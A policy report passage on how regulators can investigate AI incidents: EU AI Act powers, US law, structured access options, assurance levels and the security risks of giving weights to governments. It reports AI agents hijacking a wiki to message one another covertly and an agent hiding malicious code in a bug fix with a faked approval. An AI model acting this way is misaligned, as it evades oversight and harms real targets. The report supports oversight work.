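The regulation does not explicitly let the Commission order a developer to preserve evidence. Before opening formal proceedings, the Commission can impose interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, but only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and a preliminary finding that the developer broke the Act. It might be able to use interim measures to save logs that expire after 30 days, but it would first have to make that finding, possibly with very little evidence.

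The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation. It chooses them through an open call, from a standing list, or directly from the Act's scientific panel, and checks that they can keep sensitive material secure. It must also consider any contracts they have had with this or any other developer over at least the previous 12 months. This protects independence, but it could count against the people with the most experience. METR, for example, has recent agreements with both OpenAI and Anthropic. Under the regulation, such contracts do not automatically disqualify an expert, so the Commission could still appoint METR. The Commission's AI Office has held a workshop on the qualifications and independence these evaluators need, and published a report on it, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

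National market surveillance authorities have different powers, which cover high-risk systems such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets benefits. Article 74(12) of the Act entitles them to the developer's documentation and its training, validation and testing datasets, through remote access where appropriate, as far as their work requires. Article 74(13) entitles them to source code only if they need it to check that the system meets the Act's requirements and have already exhausted tests based on the data and documents, or found them insufficient.

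Neither paragraph mentions weights, so an authority that wanted them would have to rely on its general product safety powers. Logs are easier to obtain, because other articles require developers of high-risk systems to keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months and to give authorities access on a reasoned request. Authorities will have to wait to use some of these powers, because the EU has postponed the main duties for systems of this kind until December 2027.

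### The first EU requests

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the Commission's first formal requests to August 24. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", and developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions.

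Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, described the Commission's requests in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission wanted to know how some leading developers stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they respond to outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. It asked more than 30 companies separate questions about copyright. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it.

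In October the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about their break-ins. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office considered them insufficient. The Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

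Each company would answer these questions with its own account. Anthropic missed one of its break-ins in its first count, so the Commission would also need the transcripts used for each count.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal proceedings could open in December 2026 or January 2027. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. That suggests it had not yet used its power to test OpenAI's or Anthropic's models over these incidents.

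The companies may argue that the Act doesn't apply, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Lawyers raised this point in October, since both sets of break-ins happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's plans say the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials, so it fits an accidental escape poorly. Because the exemption applies only before a model goes on the market, investigators should establish whether each test came before or after release.

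OpenAI's agents took over a disused German-language wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts there, using it to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on September 5, 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed receiving OpenAI's incident report about the wiki but would not say when OpenAI had sent it.

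The date matters because the Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". An EU code of practice that OpenAI has signed sets a five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches and a fifteen-day deadline for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Nobody has shown measurable harm from the wiki posts, so it's unclear which deadline applied, if any. It's also unclear whether the agents ran on a released model. An investigator would need to know the model version and when OpenAI's staff first learned of the posts, but an incident report might not include either.

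### Narrower powers in the United States

California's SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish information and report incidents. A report to the state's Office of Emergency Services must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies for reporting, a short, plain description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Large developers must also regularly send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

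SB 53 does not give the office a power like the one in Article 92 to test the model or demand its weights. The state's attorney general enforces the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and can use ordinary investigative tools such as subpoenas. The attorney general can obtain emails and logs with a subpoena, but subpoenas are poorly suited to arranging weeks of experiments on a live system.

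At the federal level, comparable powers have only been proposed. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of advanced systems to give the Department of Energy material it needs for testing, which could include code, training data and weights. Developers that failed to comply would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. It concentrates on providing materials to the government and has much less detail than the EU regulation on how to study them in place.

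### Trade agreements and source code

Some trade agreements limit demands for source code. Under Article 19.16 of the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, a government cannot require a foreign company to hand over or give access to its source code, or an algorithm expressed in that code, as a condition of selling or using the software in that government's country. The article still allows a regulator or court to order the company to preserve the code and make it available for a specific investigation, inspection or legal proceeding, with safeguards against unauthorised disclosure.

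The ban in the trade agreement between the EU and the UK is broader because it is not limited to conditions of sale. Its exceptions include demands by courts, competition authorities and regulators protecting users' safety online. A regulator investigating an AI agent that paid the wrong contractor might therefore have to show that one of the exceptions applies.

These clauses are aimed mainly at governments that demand code as a condition of entering a market. They are weak grounds for objecting to an order that concerns a known failure and specifies the changes a regulator wants to see. They also probably do not cover weights, which are not source code in the usual sense.

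### The case for structured access

Structured access means letting outsiders study a model under set conditions without giving them a copy. In his 2022 paper *Structured Access*, Toby Shevlane proposed that developers keep models on their own servers and control how people use them, because anyone with a copy can modify the model and remove its restrictions.

Benjamin Bucknall and Robert Trager applied the idea to outside research in 2023. They concluded that ordinary commercial interfaces were too limited for much of this work and recommended special research interfaces that offer deeper access. In both proposals, the developer runs the interface and largely decides what outsiders can do with it. A regulator with powers like the Commission's can specify what the interface must allow.

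Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is insufficient for several reasons. Auditors can try only a tiny share of possible inputs, so they can miss rare failures and hidden triggers. They can't test the model separately from its filters, so they may not know which of the two failed. A developer that learns what the tests are can change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

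White-box access lets auditors search for problems more efficiently. They can calculate which changes to an input would most increase the probability of a bad output, while auditors without this access have to guess. They can also alter the model's activations to look for failures, or fine-tune it to see whether a suppressed ability returns. Documents and data help them choose useful tests and trace a fault to a decision the developer made.

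Casper and colleagues compare the techniques that each kind of access permits. With what they call de facto white-box access, auditors can run any analysis they like on the developer's servers but can't copy the model. This allows every white-box technique in the comparison except copying the weights. That is the strongest argument for structured access, because investigators lose very little by leaving the weights on the developer's servers.

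The case for giving regulators more than ordinary API access is strongest for audits that look for unknown failures. After an incident, investigators often already have an input that causes the failure. Their best reasons to demand more access are then to fine-tune the model, replay the failure reliably and see the developer's records.

### Six ways to arrange access

| Arrangement | What it allows | Main cost | How the developer can still shape the result |
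|---|---|---|---|
| Documents on request | Reading records that the company finds and sends | Staff time for searching, redacting and reading | By choosing the search terms |
| Special interface | Remote testing, often with fine-tuning or some internal activity | Building the interface; computing power | By leaving out functions, or serving a different version |
| On-site reading | Searching sensitive logs, code or data on company machines | Travel, supervision and slow note-taking | By controlling the search tools and opening hours |
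| Secure room | Any analysis of the weights on isolated machines | Dedicated hardware and guards | By supplying the model without its surrounding system |
| Hosted environment with white-box functions | Replaying the failure in the full system and changing its internals | A separate copy of the system and large amounts of computing power | By setting it up differently from the live product |
| Embedded evaluators | Using internal systems and questioning staff over months | Salaries and long-term security checks | By making evaluators dependent on its goodwill, or limiting what they report |

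Requesting documents is the easiest option for the regulator, but the regulator has to know what to ask for. In the invented health chatbot case, the company might answer a request for "safety test results" with the 98% summary and leave out the epilepsy transcripts. It would help to ask first for a list of the company's databases, logs and test collections, and then for records from them.

A special interface suits most replays, but it has to limit what it returns because some outputs reveal the weights. Parts of a neural network multiply a list of activations, *x*, by a table of weights, *W*:

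*y* = *Wx*

A layer of the model multiplies its input *x* by a weight matrix *W* to produce *y*. If *x* contains 10,000 numbers, anyone who can read *x* and *y* for 10,000 sufficiently different inputs can solve for *W* almost exactly. Casper and colleagues warn about this kind of reconstruction. An investigator using a probe needs only its score, so the developer's server could calculate the score and return only that number. For requests that need raw activations, Casper and colleagues suggest letting the developer object and having someone else decide.

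They also describe a "flexible query" interface. Auditors write and debug their tests on a mock model and mock data, which they can examine freely, then submit the finished tests to run on the real model and data. This suits complicated experiments, but the developer sees the tests before they run, so it is a poor choice if investigators suspect tampering.

On-site reading works well for material that investigators need to search but not keep. To avoid disruptions like those in the New York Times' lawsuit, investigators should be able to install their own search software, keep private notes, and take results off-site after a check for sensitive material.

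Investigators can work directly on the weights in a secure room. Casper and colleagues compare this with the inspection of nuclear facilities, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. A secure room is best for a long study of a model's internals, especially if the investigators don't yet know which functions they will need. It is less suitable for investigating a fault in the scaffolding or serving software, because a model in an isolated room may run without either.

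A hosted environment can include that surrounding software. Investigators can restore the recorded state, replay an agent's actions and change one activation or setting at a time. Brundage and colleagues want such environments to prevent the developer from watching or influencing the tests. They describe a pilot by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute that used secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a chip. The enclaves are designed to let two parties run a test without revealing their confidential material to each other. The pilot involved only small systems that were not in public use, so its results may not carry over to a leading model.

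An environment can also differ from the live product in small ways that matter. Brundage and colleagues say a good result in one configuration may not hold in another if the prompts, filters, search sources, tool access or user settings change. Replaying ordinary logged requests and comparing the answers with the originals could reveal such differences.

Embedded evaluators work inside the company for a long period, with access to its internal systems. They can notice a worrying test before anyone outside knows to ask about it, and they learn which records staff actually use. The European AI Office has organised a workshop on embedded evaluations of models with systemic risk, and Anthropic already gives METR access similar to an employee's. Evaluators who rely on the same colleagues every day may become reluctant to criticise them. Rotating the evaluators would help, as would having the regulator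 pay them and decide what they publish.

For a single failure such as the housing association's payment, a regulator could begin with documents and a special interface, and move to a hosted environment if the replay did not reproduce the failure. Embedding evaluators would take too long to arrange after the event and is better suited to a developer with repeated failures.

### Four levels of assurance

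Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit can justify. The higher levels require more access and depend less on the company's word. The cost estimates are theirs, and they call them very uncertain:

| Level | Length | Typical access | Estimated cost | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | API access to several versions, reasoning text, some internal documents | $300,000–600,000 | Any deliberate concealment |
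| 2, moderate | Months | Some model internals, samples of training logs and data, decision records, interviews | $1 million or more | Problems in systems nobody sampled; long-running concealment |
| 3, high | Several years | All models' internals, training data, relevant staff and communications | Several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
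| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, surprise inspections, several audit teams | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new ways of evading the checks |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought level 1 was already achievable and level 2 would be by mid-year. They thought level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon. They recommended level 1 as a minimum for all developers of frontier systems and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

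The levels are designed for audits of whole companies, so an incident investigation doesn't match any of them exactly. To find out why a chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, a regulator may need the internal access of level 3, but only to one model and for a few weeks. The column on what each level could miss is still useful. For example, if a regulator relied on level 1 access and found no warning from before the release, it couldn't report that the company had received none.

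Brundage and colleagues also think that if a company withholds access without a good reason, auditors should draw an adverse inference, which means treating the refusal as evidence against the company. Financial auditors have similar rules. Such an inference would be fair if a developer refused to show who had approved a release, but much less fair if it had deleted the logs on schedule before it learned of the harm.

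### Developers' objections

Testing a model's inputs and outputs is better than reading its source code for some questions, such as whether a lender's model approves one group more often than another. It isn't better for a failure like Anthropic's compiler bug of August 2025, where the records of code changes were a better guide to the cause than more test prompts. Google told the EU in 2021, while lobbying on the draft AI Act, that there would always be better ways to check an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, and suggested testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated.

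Developers also worry that auditors will leak their secrets. Casper and colleagues reply that contracts, training and conflict-of-interest rules could reduce the risk to about what employees already pose. They point out that AI companies regularly recruit researchers from one another, and that those researchers take knowledge with them. They are less sure that, without help from the law, companies could enforce these rules as firmly on outside auditors as on their own staff.

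Investigations can take engineers away from repairing the fault, which is a serious concern in the first days after an incident. The Commission can extend a deadline if a developer gives good reasons. But limited access can create more work than deep access. If the outside researchers had been able to search OpenAI's logs themselves, the company's engineers might have spent less time collecting records for them.

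A developer may also fear that investigators will misunderstand its systems. Under the Commission's regulation, the developer has at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings before it can be fined, and it can submit up to 50 pages of comments plus supporting evidence. It can also challenge an expert's qualifications or independence. These protections are reasonable and better than letting the developer edit the report, because readers can see both the finding and the developer's disagreement.

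### Whether regulators can use what they demand

A regulator can have the right to inspect a model but lack staff who are able to do it. Investigators with white-box access need to restore the correct version, write experiments, measure failure rates and recognise when a developer's explanation doesn't fit the data. They may also need cybersecurity or medical experts to interpret the results.

The Commission's capacity is still small or untested in several respects. The AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, as Mätzler reports. The scientific panel first met in person on November 23, 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement. An open letter that Uuk describes in a later issue argues that the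 Act's strictest duties rest on developers' own declarations, and urges the EU to build the capacity to check them.

Governments can acquire this expertise. The UK AI Security Institute tests leading models before release and has investigated an incident in its own tests. But a regulator also needs people who can drop other work when a failure occurs, because some evidence may last only days. A standing list of experts would help only if those on it had already agreed to be available and passed security checks.

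Computing power is another constraint. The housing association's replay had six conditions. If each needed 30,000 long agent runs, at about $90,000 per condition, the replay would cost about $540,000. The Commission's regulation lets it demand enough throughput for such a test but doesn't settle who pays. A developer could argue that it must provide access but not free computing, and the Commission could reply that a large bill would impede the evaluation. They should agree on who pays before an incident, because the logs could be deleted before a dispute is resolved.

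A regulator with few engineers can still do useful work with narrow tests. It could ask the developer to run a replay on inputs the regulator chose, while one of the regulator's experts watched the setup and checked the model's hash. The regulator could then repeat a random tenth of the runs itself. If the failure rate in its runs differed from the developer's by more than chance would explain, it would have grounds to demand full access. Before it had to investigate a real failure, the regulator could practise on a working model under a voluntary agreement to find out whether the interface, staff and computing power were adequate.

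## Security risks of giving sensitive artifacts to government bodies

Developers often object that a regulator might fail to protect the artifacts they hand over. The strength of this objection depends mainly on the artifact, because leaked model weights can do a great deal of harm and a leaked system prompt does little.

### Which leaks would do the most harm

| Artifact, worst first | What a thief gains | Can the developer undo the harm? |
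|---|---|---|
| Weights | Full use of the model, without monitoring or filters | No |
| Training code, reward signals and settings | Methods that make a rival's training cheaper | No, though methods go out of date |
| Training data and interaction logs | Personal data | No |
| Evaluation logs | Attack code, dangerous instructions, a list of the model's weaknesses | Partly, by fixing the weaknesses |
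| Product code, including scaffolding | Gaps in filters and tool checks | Mostly, by patching them |
| Old system prompts | Very little | Seldom necessary |

Weights are the most sensitive artifact because they contain the result of all the developer's spending on data, chips and research. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the weights avoids these costs. To run the model, the thief needs only enough computing power and the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal. The thief can also fine-tune the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. The developer can't switch off a stolen copy or get it back.

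RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly. Both models, one from Meta and one from Mistral, seem to have leaked through outsiders whom the company had trusted with a copy. Meta was sending its Llama model to approved researchers in 2023 when somebody posted it online. Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of an early customer. A regulator with its own copy would be in much the same position as these outsiders.

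Large models are still quick to copy. With one trillion parameters at one byte each, a model takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A one-gigabit connection carries a billion bits a second:

8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10⁹ bits per second = 8,000 seconds ≈ 2.2 hours

If the network limited outbound traffic to 10 megabits a second, the same transfer would take more than nine days, giving the security team much longer to notice it. Anthropic uses limits of this kind, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary of the company's document. A regulator holding a copy would need similar limits.

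Checkpoints need the same protection as finished weights. A checkpoint saved before safety training could be more dangerous than the finished model because it has not yet learned to refuse requests. Natural language autoencoders also need this protection because developers build them from copies of the model.

The second risk is the theft of training methods. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, report that from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a training run that cost $100 million with last year's methods would cost about $35 million with this year's. A rival that stole a year's worth of improvements could save about $65 million on such a run, though it would still need its own chips and data.

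Methods are also harder to contain than weights. Some can be written in a few lines of code or explained in a short conversation, so limiting network traffic does not protect them. An investigator who reads a reward formula in a guarded room can remember it. Regulators should therefore be as careful with notes and staff interviews as with files.

Leaked training data and interaction logs mostly harm people outside the company. If a user's conversation about an illness or an affair leaks, it can't be made private again.

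Evaluation logs vary so much in sensitivity that their place in the table is only an average. A transcript of a chatbot giving poor tax advice is almost harmless, but one containing a working attack on a power company's software could do more immediate damage than any training method. Logs can also show where a developer's defences are weak. Anthropic left the known weaknesses of its internal monitoring out of the public version of its risk report, partly to keep them out of search engines.

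Old system prompts pose the least security risk because many are already public. A current prompt is somewhat more sensitive because an attacker could use it to write a more convincing prompt injection, but the developer can rewrite the system prompt in an afternoon.

### RAND's security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, identified 38 ways to steal weights, and defined five security levels by the attackers that each should stop:

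| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Example of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login and an access log |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers, with every copy monitored |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and the company's own staff | Software that lets people use the weights without copying them |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, with output limits built into the hardware |
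| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network and eight independent layers of security |

In 2024, RAND judged SL5 impossible at the time and thought reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. The experts largely agreed on the lower levels but not on the upper ones, which are therefore rough guides. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

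Developers seem to be around the middle of the scale. In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic aimed for strong protection against non-state thieves. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a blog post written after April 2026, puts the leading companies at roughly SL3. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report states that the company's protections are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or the most capable state attackers, and that no leading developer meets the standard of stopping them.

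AI companies' security plans go further than their current practice. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly equal to SL4 once models can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, or can greatly speed up AI research, but Anthropic does not commit to meeting that standard unilaterally. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* notes that Google DeepMind's planning also stopped at SL4.

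In May 2026, Anthropic reported in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* that it doubted isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October, it had built a prototype and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, but it had not focused on the physical security these environments would also need.

RAND's scale also applies to regulators, because it covers separate organisations that run the model themselves. A regulator that took weights from a developer at SL3 and stored them at SL1 would undo most of the developer's work to protect them. An intelligence agency may already have suitable buildings and cleared staff, but a consumer authority probably has neither.

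### Breaches at public bodies

In 2015, the US Office of Personnel Management, which stored background checks on government employees and applicants, disclosed that intruders had taken the records of 21.5 million people, along with 5.6 million sets of fingerprints. The background check forms covered people's finances, relatives and mental health. Interaction logs contain similar details, often about people who don't know that a regulator holds the logs.

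A January 2024 intrusion at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, is a closer parallel because the breached system held files that companies had submitted to a regulator. Intruders used flaws in Ivanti software to enter CISA's Chemical Security Assessment Tool, which chemical plants had used to submit security plans and assessments of their own weak points. CISA found no evidence that anybody had copied the files, but warned the companies that intruders might have seen them. The files were encrypted, and CISA said the keys were out of the intruders' reach.

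The European Commission had two breaches in early 2026. Computing's *European Commission investigating breach of cloud systems* reports that in the first, attackers reached part of the system that manages staff phones, in a campaign that also exploited Ivanti software.

In the second, larger breach, an attacker obtained a key to one of the Commission's Amazon cloud accounts on March 19 through a compromised version of Trivy, a tool that checks software for security flaws. The Commission had received this version through normal updates. According to CERT-EU (2026), the EU institutions' cybersecurity service, the attacker took about 92 gigabytes of compressed data, which a criminal group published on March 28. The data related to websites of up to 71 clients, including at least 29 other EU bodies.

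The Commission's security team received its first alerts on March 24, five days after the attacker got the key. In five days, a one-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer the one-terabyte model more than 50 times. A transfer that size might have been noticed sooner, since unusual network traffic helped set off the alerts.

The Commission said its internal systems were unaffected and the stolen data came from the system behind public websites, so the breach is weak evidence about how safely the AI Office would store source code. But it shows that one stolen key can expose many bodies that share a system, so an AI regulator should not keep its case files on a general government platform.

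### Breaches at AI companies

AI companies have had breaches too. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology. In 2026 Anthropic accidentally released the source code of Claude Code.

Contractors are another weak point. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that members of a private online forum had been using Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview since the day the company announced its limited release. They reportedly used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor. Anthropic's risk report describes contractors at data-labelling companies who exploited a flaw to obtain a key to several models, including Mythos Preview. The two accounts may concern the same incident, though they differ on how the people gained access. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning of it, and nobody took weights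 or customer data.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a longer lapse, in which about 50,000 people working through outside vendors used Anthropic's models for eleven months without the filters that block help with biological weapons. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the record of what they would have caught. Anthropic later searched the saved conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse. The lapse was a failure of access control and involved no theft.

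Cloud hosts also hold copies of developers' weights. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a forum post, argues that Anthropic's security depends on Amazon and Google data centres that may not follow all of Anthropic's own recommendations. This is an outsider's inference from a public document, but Anthropic does depend on these companies.

These cases can't show whether governments or AI companies are more secure. Public bodies often have to disclose breaches that a private company could keep quiet, and they have held large collections of sensitive records for much longer. RAND notes that most advanced intruders go unnoticed for years, so the worst breaches could be missing from either list.

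### What a second copy adds

Giving a regulator a copy of the weights would add risk even if the regulator were as secure as the developer, because a thief would need to break into only one of the two. RAND lists extra, less secure copies among the ways attackers get around a strong defence.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that each holder has a 2% chance of losing the weights in a given year, independently of the others. With the developer alone, the risk is 2%. With a regulator's copy it is:

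1 − 0.98² ≈ 4%

If five governments each demanded a copy, there would be six holders, and the risk of at least one theft would rise to about 11%. Breaches might not be independent, since the holders could all use the same faulty software. That would make the total risk somewhat lower, but a theft from one holder would be more likely to be accompanied by thefts from others.

Several authorities may well want the same evidence. The Commission and American attorneys general have both contacted OpenAI about its agents' behaviour. They could take turns using one hosted environment, or send a joint team. Article 78 of the EU AI Act allows the authorities that enforce the Act to exchange confidential information with regulators in countries that have a suitable confidentiality agreement. Sharing one environment would slow some authorities down, and they would have to agree on who ran their tests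 first.

The developer's home government may also object. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, describes a US export-control directive as a sign of how much power Washington has over AI companies that give others access to their models' abilities. If a similar rule covered weights, an American developer might be unable to send a copy to Brussels. Letting the Commission's experts work on the developer's servers might raise fewer problems, though export rules can restrict remote access too.

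### Misuse by the state itself

A government can misuse evidence even if the evidence never leaks. Interaction logs from a product safety inquiry might show that some users take illegal drugs or have overstayed a visa. If the police or immigration authorities could search the logs, people would have reason to fear reporting a failure. The safest protection is for the developer to remove names before sending the logs to the regulator. If investigators need to link one person's conversations, the developer can replace each name with a random code and keep the list that matches codes to names.

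The conflict of interest is greater when the state is also a customer. Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld that designation two to one, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. A California court had found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

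Although that dispute was not about evidence for a safety inquiry, a government that already held a developer's weights could easily get round a refusal by running the model itself and ignoring the developer's terms of use. It could also hint that an investigation would go better if the company were more flexible about a contract. Giving the inquiry to an independent body would help, as would a law barring other uses of the evidence, but neither would protect the developer as well as keeping the weights out of the government's hands.

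Public bodies can also cause harm by running a model. On four days in July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, which it had given internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that Claude Mythos 5 was running without its cyber safeguards. In ten runs, models acted against real targets. In the most serious case, an agent picked the wrong software project, hid malicious code inside a genuine bug fix, and used a second account to fake approval of the change. A regulator replaying a dangerous failure should use a sealed network and dummy accounts, even if this makes the replay less like the original.

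### Disclosure through legal procedure

Freedom-of-information laws usually protect trade secrets. The US federal law exempts confidential commercial information, and California's SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. The EU's rules protect commercial interests and investigations unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. Weights are very unlikely to be released through a records request. The bigger danger is that an official may quote a reward formula in an email or note, and a colleague may fail to redact it when the record is released years later.

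A company under investigation can also see the evidence against it, which may include other companies' documents. Suppose the European Commission investigates one developer's tests and obtains a rival's evaluation logs for comparison. Under the Commission's implementing regulation of July 2026, the accused developer gets the documents cited in the preliminary findings, with business secrets removed. A limited number of outside lawyers and technical experts, whom the developer must name in advance, normally see the whole file unredacted.

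The outside lawyers and experts can use the documents only for that case or related ones, and they can't show them to their client. If one of them takes a job in the same market within three years of the investigation, they must tell the Commission and give assurances that they no longer have access to the documents. The regulation does not forbid the move, which is a weakness when the documents describe training methods, because a person can remember those. The Commission can withhold a document in exceptional circumstances, or require people to read it on the Commission's premises, and it should do one of these for any rival's training code.

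The Commission can also set a deadline for a company to mark its business secrets and justify each claim of confidentiality. If the company misses the deadline, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential.

### What each safeguard costs the inquiry

| Safeguard | Main risk it reduces | Cost to the inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| No copy leaves the developer | Theft from the regulator; reuse by the state | The developer can delay the work, or change the system |
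| On-site work | Theft and careless sharing of code, data or logs | Travel, supervision and less time with the evidence |
| Split custody | Theft or misuse by a single holder | No holder can act quickly alone; a lost key can destroy the evidence |
| Deletion with proof | Leaks after the case ends | Nobody can repeat the analysis from the deleted copy |
| Vetted experts | Insider theft and conflicts of interest | Weeks of checks and a smaller pool of specialists |
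| Confidentiality duties | Publication or casual disclosure | The public has to trust findings that it can't check |

Split custody means that no single body can open the evidence. The developer encrypts a file with a key, *K*, and generates a random string, *R*, of the same length. One holder, such as a court, receives *R*. The regulator receives *K* ⊕ *R*, where ⊕ compares the two strings bit by bit and writes 0 where they match and 1 where they differ. Each part alone looks like random noise. Putting them together recovers the key:

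*R* ⊕ (*K* ⊕ *R*) = *K*

The regulator can then hold the encrypted file, and a thief who takes it also needs both parts of the key. This works well for evidence that nobody may ever need to open, such as the weights of a company that is close to collapse. It protects less once investigators run the model, because the computer has to decrypt the weights to use them. Specialised chips can keep data encrypted in memory during this step, which is called confidential computing. RAND's experts strongly supported the technology, but RAND considered it unready for everyday use in mid-2024.

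Deletion is difficult to prove. A regulator can show that it wiped a disk or destroyed a key, but it can't show that nobody made another copy first. A log of every copy, kept by someone outside the investigation team, makes a claim of deletion more credible. It is also easier to verify that the only key to an encrypted file was erased than to verify that every copy of an unencrypted file was.

Article 78 requires authorities to request only data that is strictly necessary, protect it with adequate cybersecurity, and delete it once they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for. The Commission's regulation extends these duties to the independent experts it appoints. The Commission also checks these experts' security, which may rule out a university researcher who is best suited to the job, unless the Commission provides a secure place to work.

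The Commission may need evidence for ten years or more. It has five years after the conduct to fine a developer, but each step in the investigation restarts that period, up to a total of ten years plus any time spent in court. Deleting evidence early could weaken the case, but keeping it that long gives thieves more chances to steal it. For large or dangerous artifacts, the developer could keep the original under a preservation order while the regulator keeps only its hash, which it could use to detect any later change.

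The regulation's rules for sending files are less cautious. Digital transmission is the default, even for source code that a developer submits in its defence. The rules allow post or hand delivery only if digital transmission is impossible or exceedingly difficult, with no exception for sensitive files. The Commission can set technical standards for transmission, and for training code these should include encryption that hides the contents from whoever runs the network.

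### Does security justify refusing access?

Security is a good reason to refuse a regulator its own copy of the weights in most investigations, because a theft could not be undone and a hosted model usually provides better evidence. The security argument is weaker for artifacts lower in the ranking. A developer that refused to show an old system prompt on security grounds, for example, would need to explain what an attacker could do with it.

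Refusing all access to a model's internals is harder to defend, since investigators can study them without taking a copy. Goyal and colleagues point out that even an ordinary API carries some risk, because outsiders have used APIs to extract training data or train rival models on the outputs. Companies already accept this risk with paying customers, and they can limit it for a regulator by monitoring how much data leaves the server, without recording individual queries.

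Unlike customers, investigators ask for a developer's most sensitive material, so the developer can fairly require background checks and a supervised room. But this is a weak reason to refuse all investigators, because companies already give many outsiders some access. Anthropic gave 50,000 people access to models through vendors that, by its own account, often screened them poorly. Those people could only chat with the models, so the example isn't evidence that sharing weights is safe. But Anthropic would struggle to argue that letting a few vetted officials prompt the same models was too dangerous.

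Developers are also building tools that reduce the need for a copy. Anthropic has a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a particular set of weights. If a regulator could verify the check for itself, it could confirm that a hosted model was the right one without holding the weights. Anthropic also plans to publish a proposal in December 2026 on how governments can support deeper access for independent evaluators, which suggests it thinks such access can be compatible with security.

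The Commission asked leading developers how they prevent theft of their models and how they physically protect their infrastructure, according to Nemko Digital's *EU orders leading AI labs to detail security practices* (2026). Developers can reasonably ask the Commission the same questions before they send it anything. If its answers are poor, the Commission should read the evidence on the developer's premises until it can store that evidence safely.

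When a developer refuses a request, the regulator should ask it to name the artifact, the attacker it fears and the arrangement that would make access safe enough. A developer that objects to sending training code over the internet may agree to let one cleared engineer read the relevant files in a locked room. If the developer rejects every arrangement, including supervised reading on its own machines, theft is probably not its main concern.
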